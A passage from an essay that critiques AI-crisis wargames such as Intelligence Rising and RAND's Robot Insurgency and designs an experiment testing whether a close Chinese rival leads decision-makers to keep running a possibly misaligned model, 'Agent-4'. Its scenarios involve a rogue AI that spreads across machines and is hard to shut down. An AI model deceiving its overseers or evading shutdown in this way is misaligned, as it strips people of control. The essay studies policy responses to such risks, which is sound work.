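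The designers also want to influence players and policymakers. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated the Paris game, told TIME he hoped players would leave with a stronger sense of how fast things could go wrong. He told Axios he wanted to show the game to the Trump administration, to help it see that developing AI safely requires some coordination. These aims are reasonable for a teaching exercise, but most of the evidence from Intelligence Rising comes from facilitators who helped design the game, and they may remember the disasters better than the games in which little happened.

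The effect of who plays is harder to predict. Several of the 43 games took place at events for effective altruists, who tend to worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Others had players from AI companies or think tanks. Players who worry about AI ought to be more willing than most people to delay a dangerous model, so it is striking that none did. But they may also be more likely to believe that real leaders are reckless, and to play them that way. Someone who would shelve Agent-4 themselves might keep it running when playing a president because that seems more realistic.

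The lack of real stakes could also bias the results in either direction. Exercises may make pausing look easier than it is, because a player who pauses doesn't lose a company, an election or a fortune. But players may also be more willing to carry on than real leaders would be, since no one's life is at risk and they may be curious to see what happens.

Players also have less time than real officials would. Intelligence Rising fits years of events into an afternoon, which leaves little room for the second opinions, leaks and public anger that change the vote in *AI 2027*. RAND's two-hour meetings better imitate a short-timeline crisis, in which a real committee might have only a few days. But even in a few days, a real official could call in the researcher who wrote the warning and question her overnight.

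Designers seldom count what players decide. RAND's reports describe what players discussed and what capabilities they wanted. This is useful for planning but doesn't show what share of players would have overridden a warning. RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, which in an experiment would make the runs harder to compare.

Girven describes the aim of the RAND series as "not prediction but preparedness", which is a fair answer to much of this criticism. By that standard, Robot Insurgency did well. Its players asked in 2025 for a private channel to China about rogue AI, and in September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. There is no evidence that the exercises led to the agreement, but the players had found a real gap. They also discovered that they had no good way to shut down only the infected machines, which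 is better to learn in an exercise than in a real crisis.

An exercise can also show that something is possible without showing that it is likely. The first AI Futures variant showed how a determined American president might organise a pause, and the second showed how a cautious China might fail to organise one. One game is enough to find a flaw in a plan, but not to estimate how often leaders would adopt that plan.

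Some of the most relevant exercises may remain secret. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began a planning process for AGI in 2022. Officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and played out how the United States and China might act in a race under different circumstances. These officials actually had the jobs that players in other exercises imagine having, but Sullivan wouldn't disclose how the exercises ended.

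### A better experiment

A better experiment would give every group the same warning and vary only the rival. Designers could base the warning on the evidence against Agent-4, including the noise test, the probes and the replies of less worried colleagues. Each group would act as a committee of executives and officials and choose between carrying on, a partial response, a pause and permanent withdrawal, all defined in advance.

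The designers would then assign groups at random to one of three situations:

- A Chinese developer is two months behind, and the nearest American competitor is a year behind.
- An American competitor is two months behind, and China is two years behind.
- Every competitor is at least a year behind, and China is two years behind.

If groups carried on much more often with a close Chinese rival than without a close rival, the rival would explain the difference. If they carried on just as often when the close rival wasn't Chinese, the rival wouldn't have to be Chinese to have this effect, as Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument about American companies would suggest. If all three situations gave similar results, groups would be carrying on for other reasons, perhaps the ambiguous evidence or the value of the model.

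Players shouldn't know that other groups have a different rival, and the instructions shouldn't tell anyone to win a race. Facilitators would need a script, since one who expected China to matter could easily steer the discussion. Trial runs would help adjust how convincing the warning is. Under the threshold rule, a close rival changes the decision only for leaders whose estimate of the risk is in the middle range, so a warning that convinced everybody or nobody would make China look irrelevant.

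Before any discussion, each player should privately write down a choice and an estimate of the chance that the model is misaligned. Fear of China may make people doubt the evidence, an effect that is very hard to study in real decisions. In the exercise, all the groups would have the same evidence about the model, so if players with a close Chinese rival gave consistently lower estimates, rivalry would be affecting what they believed as well as how much risk they would accept.

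The number of groups needed depends on how much a close Chinese rival changes their decisions. If 80% of groups would carry on when China is a close rival and 20% would when there is no close rival, about 13 groups in each situation would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is 26 games, as many as RAND covered in each of its broader reports. If the figures were 80% and 70%, the experiment would need about 300 groups in each situation, or 600 games.

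The private answers would make a smaller effect easier to detect, because players give them before they can influence one another. With 13 players in each group, the same 26 games would produce 338 separate answers, enough to detect a fall from 80% to about 66%. These answers would show what individuals wanted rather than what committees did, and a forceful chairman could still change a committee's decision.

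The experiment is practical for organisations that already do this work. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations, and the AI Futures Project already draws the AI's goals from a range of possibilities, so it could choose how far behind China is in the same way. Recruiting the right people would be harder. Former officials and executives would be better than students, but they are busy, and few of them have had to weigh a company's best product against a safety team's doubts.

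Random assignment would remove many differences between the groups, but the players would still be in a game rather than a real crisis. If they cared less about losing to China than a president would, the experiment would underestimate the effect of rivalry. It might overestimate the effect if players believed that American leaders always race and played their roles that way.
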